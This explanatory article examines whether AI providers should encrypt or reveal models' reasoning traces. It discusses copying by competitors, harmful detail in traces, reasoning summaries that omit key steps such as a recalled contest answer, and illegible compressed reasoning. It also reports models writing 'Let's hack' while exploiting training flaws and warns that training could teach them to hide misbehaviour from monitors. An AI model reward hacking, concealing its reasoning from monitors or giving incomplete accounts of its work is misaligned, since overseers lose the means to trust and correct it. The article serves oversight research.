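Leaving commercial concerns aside, Panfilov and colleagues think that showing users the full reasoning appears preferable for safety. Many more people could then look for signs that a model was behaving badly. Showing the reasoning would also help with the problems described above, since developers could find a password in the trace before publishing a log, or notice an instruction a stranger had planted there.

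The main objection to showing reasoning traces is that competitors could copy them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) calls the traces a prime target and warns that a copied model may have the original's abilities without its safety measures. The Forum represents companies with a commercial interest in secrecy, but competitors seem to want the text. In its February report, Anthropic said that Moonshot had tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning. Competitors can reconstruct some reasoning without the trace, but hiding the trace makes copying harder and more expensive.

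Showing the trace can also reveal harmful detail. Panfilov and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 to think about which cars are easy to steal and why, but to answer only with advice for carmakers. The answer recommended better protection against theft, while the recovered trace named vulnerable makes and described their weaknesses. These weaknesses were already well known, so the trace was not very dangerous. A trace containing details withheld from the answer would be more dangerous on a subject such as biological weapons.

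A provider could encrypt only the potentially harmful passages, as Anthropic did with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although its filter would sometimes miss one. Preventing copying is therefore a stronger reason to hide the whole trace than concealing harmful content.

### What the summaries leave out

Providers offer reasoning summaries as a substitute for the trace, so the case for hiding the trace depends partly on how reliable the summaries are. The traces that Panfilov and colleagues recovered were roughly five times as long as the summaries. Summaries are meant to be shorter, but customers cannot tell whether the omitted text contained anything important.

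In one case, the summary of the model's reasoning differed from the recovered trace. The researchers gave Opus 4.8 a pentagon geometry problem from a 2025 mathematics contest. The summary begins with the model using the law of cosines to find lengths, as if it did not yet know the answer. The recovered trace begins with the model identifying a known contest problem and giving the correct answer, 60. The model then tries to remember more, wrongly dates the problem to 2019 and starts to calculate.

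Someone reading the summary would probably conclude that Opus 4.8 had solved the problem from scratch. The trace suggests that it had memorized the answer, which would make the problem a poor test of its mathematical ability. The reasoning model did not conceal this information, which was in its trace. A different model writes Claude's summaries, and it left the information out.

Another possible explanation is that the decoding model, which could read the whole trace including the final answer, copied that answer too early. The uncertain attempts to remember the problem make this less likely, because they fit a model that had recalled a number without its source.

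The summary can also hide from the customer that a trace is hard to read, because a summarizer could turn it into normal English. GPT-5 produced the barely readable trace described earlier when asked to work privately through an obscure chemistry topic and then reply only "Ready". At one point, the trace describes mistakes as "irrelevant if inaccuracies private".

These two examples prove that such things happen, but not how often. The researchers chose them as illustrations, and customers don't typically ask a model to solve a contest problem that may be in its training data or to reason in secret. The researchers also say they found a considerable number of unfaithful summaries while reading the traces.

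The evidence that reasoning traces can be hard to read is broader. The paper describes compressed, strange language as widespread in GPT models' traces and prints examples from real agent sessions. In one, GPT-5.5 plans the buttons and menus of a website. The Decoder had already described a study in which models used words such as "marinade" and "overshadow" in opaque ways.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) separates these two problems. It proposes using a language model to score a trace for legibility (how easy it is to follow) and coverage (how much of the necessary reasoning it contains). The GPT-5 trace has poor legibility. The pentagon summary reads well but omits an important step, so it would score poorly on coverage if the method were applied to summaries. Providers could publish such scores for their summaries without releasing any traces, but customers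 would have to trust the scores.

Even a full trace is imperfect evidence of how a model reached its answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews experiments in which models often used a hint placed in the prompt without mentioning it in their reasoning. It also cites work showing that a model may keep writing long after it has settled on an answer. Customers who could see the trace could check the summary against it, but they would not see everything that influenced the model.

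### Whether monitoring requires secrecy

OpenAI's monitoring argument for secrecy assumes that a reasoning trace remains useful as evidence only if the company doesn't put training pressure on it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) makes a detailed case for avoiding that pressure. Its coauthors include Pachocki and researchers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

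They argue that a model can do only so many steps of reasoning before it has to write down an intermediate result, so on a sufficiently hard task some of its reasoning must appear in the trace. People can usually understand this text because models first learn from human writing. Developers also normally reward only the final result during training, so the trace can contain things that the model has learned to keep out of its answers. For example, models exploiting flaws in their training have written "Let's hack" in their traces.

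If a developer rewards traces that look harmless, the model may learn to leave out such remarks while continuing to misbehave, which would leave a monitor with less evidence. Korbak and colleagues want developers to consider how training the trace would affect monitoring, but they do not rule out all such training, since some kinds might make models safer.

This argument is about training, and showing customers a finished model's trace does not change the model. Showing traces could still affect how later models are trained, in two ways. A company that feared lawsuits or bad press might train its next model to write more presentable traces. It might also shape the traces indirectly, by training on ratings from people who saw the reasoning along with the answers.

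A company can avoid both by not training traces for appearance and by hiding them from anyone whose ratings it uses. The indirect route should matter less for API customers, since OpenAI says it doesn't train on enterprise customers' data unless they agree. Anthropic showed with Claude 3.7 Sonnet that a company can leave reasoning unpolished and still let customers read it for at least three months.

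A provider can still train on traces it hides, and outsiders would find it harder to notice. Hiding traces also doesn't keep them readable, and many of GPT-5's hidden traces were hard to follow. Korbak and colleagues had warned that heavy training on results alone could move reasoning away from ordinary language.

The monitoring argument is a better reason for leaving reasoning unaltered than for hiding it. Korbak and colleagues make no recommendation about showing reasoning to users. They think users could find and report problems, but that visible traces "could backfire" by pressuring companies to make the traces look safe.

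### Opening the traces of older models

Panfilov and colleagues propose that providers consider eventually turning off encryption for older models that are no longer among the most capable. Providers already monitor reasoning, which OpenAI describes as one of several layers of defense during training and use. Turning off encryption would let many more people monitor the reasoning of these older models.

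The researchers said that after the August paper appeared, others could test long-held ideas about hidden reasoning on real traces instead of guessing from summaries. The recovered examples included a model reasoning about its own alignment and an agent reasoning about the program grading it. Most safety researchers outside the companies normally have no access to such material.

Waiting until a model is old to show its reasoning weakens both main objections to showing it. Competitors gain less from copying an old model, and public criticism can no longer change how it reasons because its training is finished. A company that expected to publish reasoning traces later might still train new models to write more presentable ones, but it would have less reason to do so than if customers could read the traces at release.

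Competitors can still use an older model's reasoning to train a much smaller one, and some of that reasoning will contain harmful detail. A provider could wait until freely available models were about as capable before releasing the traces, and keep dangerous passages encrypted. The decline in monitorability with GPT-6 Astra suggests that old traces would also be an imperfect guide to new models.

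The provider would also have to limit the change to new requests. If it released the old keys or decrypted old blocks for anyone who asked, strangers could again read the passwords and personal data in logs that developers have already published. It could instead return readable reasoning for new requests to the older model and continue to reject old blocks created by other accounts.
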